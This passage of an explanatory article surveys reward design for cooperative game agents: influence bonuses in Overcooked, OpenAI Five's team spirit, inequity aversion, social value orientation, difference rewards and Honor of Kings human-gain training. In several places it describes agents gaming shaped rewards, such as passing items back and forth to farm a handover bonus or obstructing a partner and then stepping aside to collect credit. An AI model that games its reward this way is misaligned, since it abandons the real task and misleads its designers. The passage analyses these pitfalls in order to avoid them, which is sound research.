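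These percentages come from a work in progress that gives no measure of how much they varied between training runs. They also can't show whether people would enjoy playing with the defensive agent, because its partner was a scripted player that shoots according to its rules. A person may dislike being left to do all the attacking.

### Influence shaping in *Overcooked*

A handover in *Overcooked* earns no reward until somebody serves the soup, so agents can miss a plan that is obvious to a person. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) studied a kitchen called Pipeline, where three players do best by passing items along a line. Agents trained with two standard methods for teams earned 68 and 63 per cent less than a simple hand-written passing rule. They rarely discovered that putting an item down could be useful because a teammate would then use it, even though they weren't competing.

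Sheng and Paleja did not choose a particular helpful act to reward. At each step, their method identifies a key action, the one likely to change the kitchen most, judged by where the players and objects are and who is holding what. It then rewards an agent for making its teammates more likely to take that action soon:

influence bonus = average over teammates of max(q − ω, 0)

Here ω (omega) is the predicted probability that a teammate will take the key action within the next four steps, based only on the current situation. The probability q is the same prediction when it also takes into account what the agent has just done. Two models learn to make these predictions during training.

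Suppose an agent puts an onion on a counter. This raises the predicted probability for one teammate from 0.30 to 0.50 and lowers it for the other from 0.20 to 0.15. The first change counts as 0.20 and the second as zero, so the bonus is 0.10. In practice the bonuses are much smaller, typically a few thousandths per step even after multiplication by 5, while a soup earns 20.

Sheng and Paleja also tested whether a simpler bonus would work by training agents with a direct reward for handovers, in which one agent drops an item and another soon picks it up. The table gives average scores for teams of three agents over 12 training runs.

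| Bonus for coordination | Pipeline | Asymmetric Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 105.1 | 176.7 |
| Direct reward for handovers | 48.0 | 107.7 |
| Influence bonus | 155.5 | 195.6 |

Agents given the direct reward did worse than agents given no bonus. In some runs they passed items back and forth to collect the reward and made no progress with the soup, and in others they largely ignored it. The influence bonus raised the average score by almost half in Pipeline and by about a tenth in Asymmetric Advantages.

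The influence bonus did not solve the problem. The percentages for the two standard methods imply that the passing rule scored about 328 in Pipeline, roughly twice as much as agents with the influence bonus. The bonus's results also depended on how far ahead the models looked. Models that looked only one step ahead missed teammates who needed time to walk to the counter, while models that looked seven steps ahead gave agents credit for things their teammates would have done anyway. Scores in Pipeline were 32 per cent lower with seven steps than with four. In some kitchens where coordination is easier to discover, agents trained in ordinary self-play did better than those with the bonus. In the three-player Coordination Ring, they scored 262.5, compared with 213.5 for agents with the bonus.

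The bonus also doesn't fully prevent competition. Because of the max in the formula, an agent loses no reward when it makes a teammate less likely to act, so it could block a path and then earn a bonus for moving aside. But if the agent always moves aside in that situation, an accurate model of the situation will learn to predict this, q and ω will be equal, and the bonus will disappear.

### Playing with people

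Sheng and Paleja tested their full method with 30 people. Ten played one-on-one with an agent, and the other 20 formed ten pairs that each played with one agent at a time. Everyone played in three kitchens, without talking, and with three different agents. One agent used the full method, and the other two, MEP and GAMMA, had trained with a wide variety of partners for comparison. The game moved on only when every player had chosen an action, so the agents could not gain an advantage by acting quickly.

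When one person played with an agent in Pipeline, team scores averaged 251.4 with the new agent, 217.0 with MEP and 173.7 with GAMMA. When two people played with an agent in Forced Coordination, the averages were 479.1 with the new agent, 435.1 with MEP and 423.0 with GAMMA. The new agent's four leads over MEP and GAMMA in these results were statistically significant, but the differences in the other eight comparisons were not.

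The study is only indirect evidence for the influence bonus, because the agent that people played with did not receive it. The bonus went to a set of practice teams, and the agent then learned to play with members of those teams. While it learned, it received a different bonus whenever its team's play became more like that of the better practice teams. There was no penalty when the play became less like theirs, so in principle the agent could have collected this bonus repeatedly by drifting away and coming back, like the bicycle. Sheng and Paleja left out the penalty to keep training stable, and kept the bonus small so that the agent would not neglect the soup to pursue it.

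Like any team score, these results also don't show whether people had more to do. People in the pairs still trusted the agents less than they trusted each other.

### Why designers fade bonuses out

A bonus is most useful early in training, when the agent has not yet found out how to score. Later it can pull the agent away from the score, as it did with the player who kept touching the ball. Designers therefore often multiply the bonus by a weight w and reduce the weight as training goes on:

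training reward = r + wF, with w falling from 1 to 0

PyTorch's *Debugging RL*, a troubleshooting guide for training agents, suggests reducing the weight of auxiliary rewards in this way, and the small rewards for chopping in the burrito kitchen also faded like this. Sheng and Paleja instead used a fixed weight, chosen so that the influence bonus would matter while soups were rare and become minor once agents served them regularly.

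Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that earlier proofs about potential-based bonuses assume that a state's potential does not change. Fading the bonus during a game breaks this assumption. An agent might then gain 7 on entering a state and give back only 6 on leaving it, so the amounts no longer cancel. Changing the bonus's weight only between games avoids this, because the potentials stay fixed within each game.

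Whether the agent keeps helping as the bonus fades depends on the reward that remains. In Case 1 with an individual reward, leaving A is worth 4 + 7w to the agent and taking it is worth 10. Once w falls below about 0.86, taking A is again the better choice, and an agent that keeps exploring will probably return to it. With a shared reward, leaving A is worth 14 + 7w, which is more than 10 even when w reaches zero. A designer can therefore safely fade out a bonus that only helps the agent discover what the reward already favours, but has to keep one that is the agent's only reason to leave the target to its partner.

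## Giving the agent a share of its partner's reward

A bonus for leaving a target to the partner rewards one particular act, and the designer has to define that act so that the agent can't collect the bonus without helping. Rewarding the agent for its partner's points avoids this difficulty, because the agent earns nothing extra until the partner scores. The basic form is the mixed reward from the apple corridor:

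training reward = agent's own reward + w × partner's reward

The number w is the *prosocial weight*. The designer can set it to 0 for an individual reward, to 1 for a shared one, anywhere in between, or above 1.

### How large the weight has to be

Helping usually costs the agent some points and brings the partner some. It raises the agent's training reward when

w > points the agent gives up ÷ points the partner gains

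In Case 1, the agent loses 6 points by leaving target A, and its partner gains 10, so the agent leaves once w exceeds 0.6. In Case 2, the faster agent loses 10 points by leaving A, and its partner gains only 8 on average. The agent then leaves only once w exceeds 1.25, so the partner's points have to count for more than the agent's own.

The threshold also depends on the partner's skill. If the partner in Case 2 catches A with probability p, the weight must exceed 1/p for the agent to leave A. That is 1.01 for a partner who catches it 99 times in 100 and 3.33 for one who catches it 30 times in 100. An agent with a weight of 1.5 would leave A to anyone who catches it more than two times in three, and take it from weaker players. With a weight of 4, it would also leave A to many of the weaker players. But with a partner who catches A 30 times in 100, the team would give up 10 points to gain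 an average of 3, which is worthwhile only if the partner wants catches more than a high team score.

### Team spirit in *Dota 2*

The best-known use of a prosocial weight is in OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at *Dota 2* in 2019. In this game, two teams of five players each control a character called a hero, and OpenAI Five used five copies of one neural network to control a whole team. OpenAI (2018) introduced a setting called "team spirit", written τ (tau), and Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula:

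hero's training reward = (1 − τ) × hero's own reward + τ × team's average reward

At τ = 0 each hero receives only its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five receive the team average. In a two-member version of Case 1, the agent's two choices are equally rewarded at τ = 0.75. Taking A gives 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.25, and leaving it gives 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 7 = 6.25. Above that value the agent leaves A. No value of τ is high enough to change the agent's choice in Case 2, because even τ = 1 only gives the partner's points the same weight as the agent's own. In a team of five, each teammate's reward is a smaller share of the average, so the threshold in Case 1 would be higher, at about τ = 0.88.

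The penalty for dying shows what the setting does in *Dota 2*. A hero that dies receives −1. With τ = 0.3, its own death costs it 0.76 and a teammate's death costs it 0.06. With τ = 1, either death costs it 0.2. (These figures leave out later adjustments for the enemy team's rewards and the stage of the game.)

Berner and colleagues wanted τ to end at 1, so that heroes would act for the success of the whole team. They started lower because a low τ gives each hero a clearer signal about which of its actions earned reward while it learns basic skills such as fighting. τ rose from 0 to 1 according to the 2018 account, but from 0.3 to 1 according to the later paper.

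Berner's team compared several values of τ in smaller training runs of about a week. At first, agents with τ = 0 improved fastest. Those with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them, and 0.5 was best at the higher skill levels these runs reached. The comparison went up to only 175 on a skill scale where random play scores 0, a hand-written program about 105 and the version that beat the champions 254. The results support starting with a low τ, but the claim that τ = 1 is best late in training remains a hypothesis. In a second full training run, τ went no higher than 0.8, and the resulting agent still won more than 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. That run also used the final version of the game and network from the start, so its success doesn't show which value of τ is best.

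These comparisons measure how well copies of the same network play together, and there is much less information about how the agents play with humans. OpenAI (2019) reported that the agents had a "rudimentary ability" to play alongside people, despite training only with copies of themselves. Testers said they felt supported, learned from the agents and had fun. One of them, the commentator Sheever, recalled that a hero on the same team "gave his life for me at some point". A high τ reduces the reward an agent loses by making such a sacrifice, but one anecdote can't show that this was the cause.

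The public then played 35,466 cooperative games over a few days. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reproduces the totals OpenAI released, which include wins and losses for the competitive games but only the number of cooperative ones. So we can't tell from them whether people did better with these agents than with human teammates, or whether team spirit made any difference.

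### Penalising unequal rewards

A prosocial weight rewards the agent for each of its partner's points, no matter which of them is ahead. *Inequity aversion* instead penalises the gap between them. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took the idea from an economic model of human fairness. For two players, the formula is

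training reward = own − α × max(partner − own, 0) − β × max(own − partner, 0)

The α term penalises the agent for having less reward than its partner, and the β term penalises it for having more. Hughes and colleagues compare these penalties to envy and guilt. In larger groups, the agent's penalty is the average over all the other players.

The two penalties have opposite effects in Case 1. With only the penalty for being ahead, taking A is worth 10 − 10β and leaving it is worth 4, so the agent leaves A once β exceeds 0.6. In Case 2, the same penalty makes the agent leave A once β exceeds about 0.76. Taking both targets is worth 14 − 14β there, while leaving A is worth 4 − 0.8β on average, because the partner misses one time in five, and the agent then finishes 4 points ahead.

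The penalty for being behind makes the agent less willing to help, because leaving A puts the partner 6 points ahead. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. In Case 1, an agent with those settings would value taking A at 9.5 and leaving it at 4 − 5 × 6 = −26.

In a longer game, players score at different moments, so comparing their rewards step by step would show gaps that soon close. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals in which older rewards fade:

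running total now = γλ × previous running total + new reward

Here γ is the discount factor, and λ (lambda) is another number that controls how fast old rewards fade. If γλ = 0.9 and the partner picks up an apple one step before the agent does, then on the second step the partner's total is 0.9 and the agent's is 1, so the agent is ahead by 0.1 rather than 1.

Hughes and colleagues tested five agents at a time in Harvest and Cleanup, the two apple games in which selfish play ruins the supply. Agents could also fine each other. Ordinary agents failed to cooperate in either game. In Cleanup, the penalty for being ahead led agents to clean more, while the penalty for being behind did not increase cooperation. In Harvest, the penalty for being behind worked much better, even when only one of the five had it, because that agent fined the others for over-harvesting.

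Fines can be useful among selfish programs, but they are a poor model for helping a person. An agent penalised for being behind can reduce the penalty by scoring more or by making its partner score less. A designer who wants a helper would do better to use only the penalty for being ahead. These experiments included no human players, so they don't show how a human partner would respond to either penalty.

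### Setting a target for the division of rewards

Psychologists call a person's preference about how to divide resources between themselves and others their *social value orientation*. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists several orientations besides the selfish one. A competitive person tries to maximise their lead over others, a prosocial person tries to maximise the total for everyone, and an altruistic person tries to maximise what others get.

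McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a reward by expressing each division as an angle:

reward angle = arctan(average reward of the others ÷ own reward)

The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° if it gets nothing. The designer chooses a target angle, and the agent pays a penalty for missing it:

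training reward = own reward − k × |target angle − reward angle|

In Case 1, taking A gives an angle of 0°, and leaving it gives arctan(10/4), or about 68°. With a target of 45°, taking A misses by 45° and leaving it misses by about 23°. The agent leaves A when k is above about 0.28 points per degree, because the reduction in its penalty is then worth more than the 6 points it loses.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch that agents strip bare never recovers. The table gives the average total reward per group.

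| Target angles in the population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | −10 |
| All 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Varied, with an average of 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

A target of equal shares (45°) made little difference. Players with 1 point each meet it exactly as well as players with 10 points each, so the penalty gives them no direct reason to increase the total. The 90° agents did much better, though McKee's team had chosen k by testing which values worked best for those agents. A small part of the 90° population also collected most of its rewards.

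The team describes this as a variant of the "lazy agent" problem. Some agents learn to do all the work that benefits the group, regardless of who else is in it, and neglect their own collecting. Populations with varied targets did better in Cleanup but worse in HarvestPatch.

### How people responded in the Coins game

The best evidence about people comes from three experiments by McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*. Their agents used a simpler version of social value orientation, which the extended version of *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* defines as

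training reward = own reward × cos θ + other player's reward × sin θ

Dividing this reward by cos θ gives the basic form with w = tan θ, so w is 0 at 0° and 1 at 45°. The agent would leave A at angles above about 31° in Case 1 and above about 51° in Case 2. At 45°, it would therefore still take both targets in Case 2.

In this version of Coins, picking up any coin earns 1 point, but picking up a coin of the other player's colour also takes 2 points from that player. A coin of the other player's colour is therefore worth 1 − 2w to an agent, so an agent with w above 0.5 should leave it. In training, the agents with w = 0 learned to collect coins quickly but never learned to leave the other player's. Their combined score stayed near zero, because each coin of a player's own colour adds 1 to the total and each coin of the wrong colour subtracts 1. The agents with w = 1 learned more slowly and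 collected fewer coins, but they learned to avoid the wrong colour.

McKee, Bai and Fiske made two versions of each agent, a steady one and a "trembling" one that replaced half its actions with random moves. In the first two studies, each person played 12 one-minute games, three with each of the four agents. They rated the agent after every game, and after every second game they said which of two agents they preferred. In the third study, each person played a single game with one agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. People received money for their own points in all three studies. In the second and third studies, every payoff was 2 points higher so that nobody could lose points.

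The table gives average ratings on a five-point scale that starts at 0. The last two rows show how strongly two measures predicted people's preferences. An odds ratio of 2 means an increase of one standard deviation in the measure doubles the odds of preferring the agent or choosing to play with it again.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 101 | 99 | 301 |
| Warmth of agents with w = 1 | 2.52 | 2.48 | 2.14 |
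| Warmth of agents with w = 0 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Competence of steady agents | 2.53 | 2.49 | 2.75 |
| Competence of trembling agents | 2.00 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Odds ratio for warmth | 3.02 | 5.56 | 2.27 |
| Odds ratio for the person's score | 2.13 | 1.50 | 1.47 |

People saw the agents with w = 1 as far warmer. In the first two studies, they preferred these agents to both agents with w = 0, despite rating them as slightly less competent. Of the two selfish agents, people preferred the trembling one, and higher competence ratings were associated with slightly lower preference. This may be because a skilful selfish agent takes more of the person's coins.

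The third study is especially useful because people could choose to play alone. That option is closer to the idle-agent baseline than the target-catching experiment, which only offered a choice between two agents. Each extra point of perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds that someone would play with the agent again, while perceived competence had no significant effect. The person's score also predicted the choice, but less well than warmth did.

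Changing the weight clearly changed how people saw the agents. The link between warmth and choice is less certain, because people rated the agent just before choosing, and a warm agent also left them more coins. Coins also differs from games in which an agent is meant to assist someone, because its players have separate scores and no common task, and a selfish agent directly harms its partner under the original rules. Case 2 requires a weight above 1, and the experiments included no such agent.

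### Helping as a hedge against a poor model of the human

A designer may give the agent a share of the human's reward even if the only aim is to raise the agent's own score. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Interacting with Humans* (Shapira and Azaria, 2022) proposed this for agents that rely on an inaccurate model of human behaviour. When people depart from the model's predictions, they are likely to do so to their own benefit. An agent that has planned for the human's benefit should lose less when this happens. People may also cooperate more with an agent that isn't completely selfish.

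Their agent maximises

s × agent's score + (1 − s) × human's score

where s is a number between 0 and 1. This is the basic form with w = (1 − s)/s. To choose s, Shapira and Azaria estimate what the agent will really score. Let H be a high score, L a low one, m the accuracy of the human model, and c the correlation between the agent's and the human's scores. After simplification, their estimate is

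expected score = L + (H − L) × [m × s(1 − s/2) + c × (1 − s)]

The first term in the square brackets is what the agent gains by pursuing its own score. The factor (1 − s/2) reflects an assumption that the human model becomes less reliable as the agent becomes more selfish, until its accuracy has halved at s = 1. The second term is what the agent gains indirectly by pursuing the human's score. The estimate is highest at

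s = 1 − c/m

So the agent should give the human's score more weight when the two scores tend to rise together or when the human model is poor. The best value of s depends heavily on the assumption about accuracy. If accuracy fell to zero at s = 1 instead of halving, the best s would be half as large.

Shapira and Azaria tested the formula in two games. In the first, the agent and a person approach each other on a narrow road, and one has to pull aside to let the other pass. Each player earns 30 points for getting across, loses 1 for every step on the way, and loses 100 in a collision. In the second, they clean up five pieces of dirt. A player loses 5 points for moving and 1 for standing still, but both receive 100 once all the dirt is gone, whoever cleaned it. The road experiments had 470 participants and the cleaning experiments had 412. The cleaning scores in the table are on a different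 scale from the game's points.

| Game and agent | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| Road, own score only | −5.33 | −6.03 |
| Road, equal weights | −2.35 | −4.09 |
| Road, weight from the formula | 15.87 | 17.12 |
| Cleaning, own score only | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| Cleaning, weight from the formula | 1.19 | 0.64 |
| Cleaning, short route to all the dirt | 0.83 | 0.86 |

In the road game, the formula gave s = 0.13, so a point for the human counted almost seven times as much as a point for the agent. Both players scored far more than they did when the agent was selfish and pursued only its own score, though the results for the selfish agent came from an earlier experiment. In the cleaning game, s was between 0.42 and 0.74, depending on the map. The agent scored slightly more than the selfish one, and people scored much more. People stood still an average of 1.2 times per game, versus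 8.8 with the selfish agent, which suggests that they were more willing to share the work.

The new agent is more helpful than the selfish one to people who want points, but people scored most with a simple program that followed an efficient route around the dirt. The formula gives the weight that should be best for the agent, which may not be the best one for the person.

An extreme weight can also fail. Shapira and Azaria tried s = 0 in the road game, which left only the human's score in the objective. The agent pulled aside and stayed there, so it kept out of the person's way but never reached its own destination.

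### The partner's reward and its scale

To use any of these designs, the designer must know the partner's reward, which may differ from the partner's points. If the partner in Case 2 wants the team to score as much as possible, a weight of 1.5 makes the agent a worse partner, because the team's expected total falls from 14 to 12. Shapira and Azaria leave for future work the games in which the human's reward is unknown, and suggest learning that reward from the person's behaviour.

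The two rewards also need a common scale. Suppose a designer records the partner's catch of A as 1, to mark a success, while the agent's own catch still counts as 10. The agent in Case 1 then gives up 6 points for its partner to gain 1, and the threshold rises from 0.6 to 6, although the game hasn't changed. Adding a bonus to the agent's own reward can also shift the threshold. Even when all the players have the same reward function, the designer has to decide how much each event counts. In *Dota 2*, OpenAI's team set these values by hand from their knowledge of the game, so that gaining about 167 units of gold offset one death.

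### Partners who take advantage

A fixed weight stays the same however the partner behaves. In Coins under the original rules, if a person takes ten of the agent's coins, the person gains 10 points and the agent loses 20. An agent with w = 1 has no immediate reason to respond by taking the person's coins, since each one would still give the agent 1 point and take 2 from the person, so the person can keep taking everything.

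This isn't necessarily a fault in an agent meant to help, because its own points may not matter to anyone. It becomes a fault if it leaves other teammates worse off, or if the person stops trying in a game they wanted to practise.

Evidence on how often people exploit generous agents is mixed. McKee, Bai and Fiske cite earlier work that found people "keen to exploit benevolent AI", but some of their own participants felt guilty about doing so. One wrote of a generous agent, "It made me feel bad so I tried not to take many points". In the cleaning game, people spent less time standing still with the more considerate agent than with any other, although they could have left the work to it.

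### Reward for successes the agent did not cause

An agent with a prosocial weight also receives reward when its partner succeeds alone. In principle this doesn't affect the agent's best policy, because it gets that reward whatever it does, but in practice the extra reward can make the effects of its own actions harder to detect.

Suppose the partner in Case 1 also chases other targets and, by luck, scores either 0 or 100 points from them in each game. With w = 1, leaving A is still worth 4 points more to the agent than taking it, but the partner's luck moves the agent's reward 50 points above or below its average. The agent would have to try each choice about 1,250 times before the expected difference was twice its standard error. With an individual reward, it could compare the two choices after trying each once, but it would learn to take A.

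Raising τ gradually, as in *Dota 2*, lets agents learn basic skills before this noise becomes severe, but doesn't remove it. A more direct remedy is to estimate what the partner would have scored anyway and reward the agent only for the difference.

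## Rewarding only the difference the agent makes

Credit assignment can also go wrong between an agent and a person. If a human partner scores 8 points in a round without help, an agent whose reward includes the partner's points receives those 8 points even if it only follows the partner around.

### Difference rewards

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, proposed a reward that counts only each program's own contribution to its team. They called it the "Wonderful Life" reward, after the film in which a man sees what the world would be like without him. Researchers now usually call it a *difference reward*:

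difference reward = team's result − team's result if the agent had not acted

In Case 1 of the two-target game, the partner catches target A whenever the agent leaves it. We again assume that the partner also scores 0 or 100 points elsewhere by luck, and compare the agent with one that stands still.

| Agent's choice | Team's result | Team's result if the agent stands still | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
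| Take A | 10 + luck | 10 + luck | 0 |
| Take B, leave A | 14 + luck | 10 + luck | 4 |

With the difference reward, taking A earns nothing, because the partner would have caught it anyway. The luck is the same in both results, so it cancels out. The agent needed about 1,250 tries of each choice to detect the 4-point advantage of leaving A when the reward was shared, but it now needs only one try of each.

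*COSAC* (2026), a paper on teams whose members act in turn, restates the two properties that Wolpert and Tumer wanted in a reward. The reward should be "factored", meaning that if the other players' actions are held fixed, it ranks an agent's actions in the same order as the team's result does. It should also vary as little as possible with what the other players do. The difference reward in the table has both properties.

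A difference reward ranks the agent's actions in the same order as the team score does, so it can't correct a wrong objective. In Case 2, where the partner catches A 80 per cent of the time, the team expects 8 points if the agent stands still. The agent earns 14 − 8 = 6 for taking both targets and 12 − 8 = 4 for leaving A, so it still takes both. A designer who wants the partner to have something to catch must apply the subtraction to the partner's own reward and give the result enough weight.

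### Calculating what would have happened

The luck cancels only if the designer can find out what the team would have scored without the agent but with the same luck. A designer who knows only that the team averages 60 points without the agent (10 from A and 50 from luck) can subtract 60, but the agent's reward for taking A is then either −50 or +50. This reward is correct on average but as noisy as before.

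Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, built a simulator that can replay any moment with the same random events. Eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fight a fire that spreads randomly across a grid. The simulator calculates an agent's difference reward by running the same step with and without the agent's water or firebreak and comparing how much burns. Using the same learning method for both rewards, the final burn score, which measures how long each part of the map burned, was 26.6 per cent with a shared reward and 20.9 per cent with the difference reward. The difference reward did better in all eight pairs of training runs.

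An agent with a human partner has to estimate the difference it makes, because the same moment can't be replayed with a person to test another action. Moghaddasi also tested learned estimates, using the approach that *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced. A neural network predicts the team's return for each action an agent could have taken, and the agent's credit is the prediction for its chosen action minus the average over all its actions. Agents trained on this credit did no better than agents trained on a shared reward. The networks predicted the team's return well, but their credit estimates for single actions were 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. Accurate predictions of the team's return are therefore weak evidence that a network can estimate each agent's contribution.

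The designer also has to decide what "without the agent" means. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) removed one program's contribution at a time from a team that writes medical reports. The program that combined the contributions then had to work from incomplete material, which never happens in normal use, so the difference partly measured how well that program handled missing material. Removing one of five players from a team game would cause the same problem. Replacing the agent with a different one avoids this, and the main method designed for human partners does so.

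### What *Honor of Kings* players wanted

Gao and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain. They tested it in *Honor of Kings*, where a team wins by destroying the other side's crystal. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025), a 2020 system from Tencent, the game's publisher, won 95.2 per cent of 42 matches against professionals. Gao's team started from a Tencent agent called Wukong, which had trained to win in teams of only agents.

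In the team's survey of players, which put a high "most valuable player" (MVP) score ahead of victory, each person could vote for up to five goals from a list of eight or add others. The other leading goals were taking part in fights, "highlights" such as defeating several enemies in a row, and collecting resources. Gao and colleagues left victory to the agent's existing reward and turned the other four goals into a human reward:

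| Goal | What the human player does | Human reward |
|---|---|---|
| MVP score | Defeats an enemy hero, or assists in a defeat | 1 |
| | Dies | −1 |
| | Damages an enemy hero | 0.3 |
| | Keeps health high (health raised to the fourth power) | 3 |
| Participation | Joins team fights (share of players taking part) | 1 |
| Highlights | Scores a double, triple, quadruple or quintuple kill | 2 |
| Resources | Gets a red or blue "buff", a temporary boost | 1 |
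| | Gets a "health cake", which restores health | 1 |

Under its existing reward, the agent earned 4 for destroying the enemy base, but it also earned smaller amounts along the way, including 0.1 for attacking a monster and 0.005 for each unit of gold. This helps explain why the original agent competed with people for monsters.

### Two stages of training

During training, a program that had learned from records of human play took the human's place. Gao and colleagues rated its skill at the level of the top 1 per cent of players.

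In the first stage, the original agent, its policy frozen, played alongside this human model. A neural network learned to predict, from the human model's recent play, how much human reward the model would go on to collect. This prediction, which Gao and colleagues call the *human primitive value*, is the baseline.

In the second stage, the baseline network was frozen and the agent started learning again. For each action, the training program calculated

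human gain = human return after the action − human primitive value

A second network, the gain network, learned the average size of the gains that were above zero. The agent's policy then changed according to

advantage on the agent's own task + α × (human gain − average positive gain)

with α set to 2. The first stage took 12 hours and the second 40, on 288 graphics processors.

Suppose the baseline is 8. If the agent follows the person around and the person's return is still 8, the gain is 0. If it protects the person and the return rises to 10, the gain is 2. If it gets in the way and the return falls to 5, the gain is −3.

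Only half the training games included the human model, because the agent became worse at winning when every game included it. In the other half, the agent played with other agents and learned only from its original reward. A switch in the network's input indicated which kind of game it was in.

### What the subtraction can change

Gao and colleagues argue that rewarding an agent for what the human achieves alone teaches it the wrong behaviour, and that subtracting the baseline prevents this. A standard result in reinforcement learning casts doubt on the explanation. Methods of this type raise or lower the probability of each action in proportion to its advantage. If b(s) is any number that depends on the state but not on the action, subtracting it changes the average update by

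−b(s) × Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = −b(s) × ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = −b(s) × ∇1 = 0

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇ gives the direction in which to change the network's settings to increase the quantity after it. The probabilities always add up to 1, so an equal push on every action doesn't change the average update. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* uses this argument to show that its baseline reduces noise without affecting that average.

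The human primitive value and the average positive gain are both such numbers. For comparison, Gao's team also trained an agent directly on human reward, using the human's average return with the current agent as the baseline. The two methods therefore differ only in how much they subtract. If the agent is equally likely to follow, protect or obstruct, as in the table, the human's average return is 7.67.

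| Agent's action | Human's return | Human gain | Advantage, direct human reward | Advantage, human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 8 | 0 | +0.33 | −2 |
| Protect | 10 | 2 | +2.33 | 0 |
| Obstruct | 5 | −3 | −2.67 | −5 |

Each number in the last column is 2.33 lower than the one beside it. If the policy gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, both methods change the scores by the same amounts, averaged over many games: +0.11 for following, +0.78 for protecting and −0.89 for obstructing. In theory, then, an agent trained on human gain should end up with the same best policy as one trained directly on human reward.

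Gao's method subtracts the baseline only when judging an action by everything that follows it. Adding the gains up as rewards would teach the agent to cause trouble and then fix it. For example, an agent might first obstruct the person, which lowers the baseline for the next moment to 5, and then step aside so that the person recovers to 8. The gains at the two moments are 0 and 3, a total of 3, while protecting the person from the start gives gains of 2 and 0, a total of 2. Gao's method avoids this problem because the decision to obstruct has a gain of 0 and the decision to protect has a gain of 2.

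### Samples without a positive gain

The policy learns from every sample, so the explanation is not that the method throws away unhelpful actions. Gao and colleagues describe a filter that removes samples whose gain is zero or negative. An earlier version of the paper mentions it in connection with both the policy and the gain network, but the published version mentions it only for the gain network, which matches the step-by-step algorithm in the appendix. In the example, the gain network leaves out obstructing when it calculates its average of 2, but obstructing still counts against the agent, with an advantage of −5.

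Counting negative gains as zero in the policy's own samples would change the objective for the worse. Suppose the agent can also start a reckless fight, after which the person's return is 14 half the time and 2 the other half. The average is 8, so the fight is no better than following. But if negative gains counted as zero, the fight would earn an average reward of (6 + 0)/2 = 3, more than the 2 for protecting. The agent would learn to start reckless fights because the person's losses would not reduce its reward.

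In the published algorithm, the filter raises the baseline, so the agent has to beat the average *helpful* action, not just the average action, to get a positive signal. This doesn't change the long-run average update, but it can still affect training for at least two reasons.

An agent learns from limited batches of games. If a batch happens to include a lot of following, direct human reward makes following more likely (+0.33), while human gain makes it less likely (−2). *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) found that baselines producing equally noisy updates still led to different learning. With a low baseline, agents tended to commit to actions they had already tried, and with a high one they tended to move away from them. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) suggests that this effect may matter more than noise. In Gao's experiment, the directly rewarded agent could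 have settled on following before it had tried much else. The risk would have been greatest early on if its value network started untrained, because every action by a reasonably successful partner would then have looked good.

The proof also assumes that the data come from the current policy. Gao's team used a version of PPO, which trains on slightly older data and stops raising or lowering an action's probability once it has changed by 20 per cent. When that limit applies to some actions and not others, the equal pushes no longer cancel. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that when language models are trained on older data with a similar limit, the choice of baseline changes the update itself.

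Either effect could explain the difference between the two agents, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Gao and colleagues varied α and the conditions under which the agent helps, but they don't report a run with direct human reward and a higher baseline. Such a run would take little extra work and would help separate the two effects. If that agent also stopped following people needlessly, a separate estimate of what people achieve with the old agent would be unnecessary.

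### Results with the human model

Gao and colleagues compared three agents over 10,000 games each: the original, one trained directly on human reward, and one trained on human gain. Both new agents improved the human model's results on all four goals, and the one trained on human gain did best on most of them.

The directly rewarded agent won far fewer games. It followed the human model throughout the match, apparently to increase participation and highlights, and neglected its own job. The gain-trained agent's win rate fell only slightly. It also followed the human model more than the original agent did, but Gao's team judged that most of this was useful.

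The agent's constant following has two possible causes, which Gao and colleagues don't clearly separate. The agent may have received credit for fights the human would have won alone. Or following may have raised the human reward, since the participation item depends on how many players join a fight, and a companion who is always there can join every one. In the second case, subtracting a baseline would not remove the gain from following, so the designer would have to change the reward table.

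### Results with people

Gao and colleagues then ran matches with 30 people, 15 from the top 1 per cent of players and 15 from the top 30 per cent. Each person played 20 matches in a team with four agents, without knowing whether the agents were all original or all gain-trained. The opponents were always four original agents and the human model. The researchers lengthened the agents' reaction time from 193 to 320 milliseconds so that they wouldn't have an unfair advantage.

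| | Top 1%, original agent | Top 1%, gain-trained agent | Top 30%, original agent | Top 30%, gain-trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
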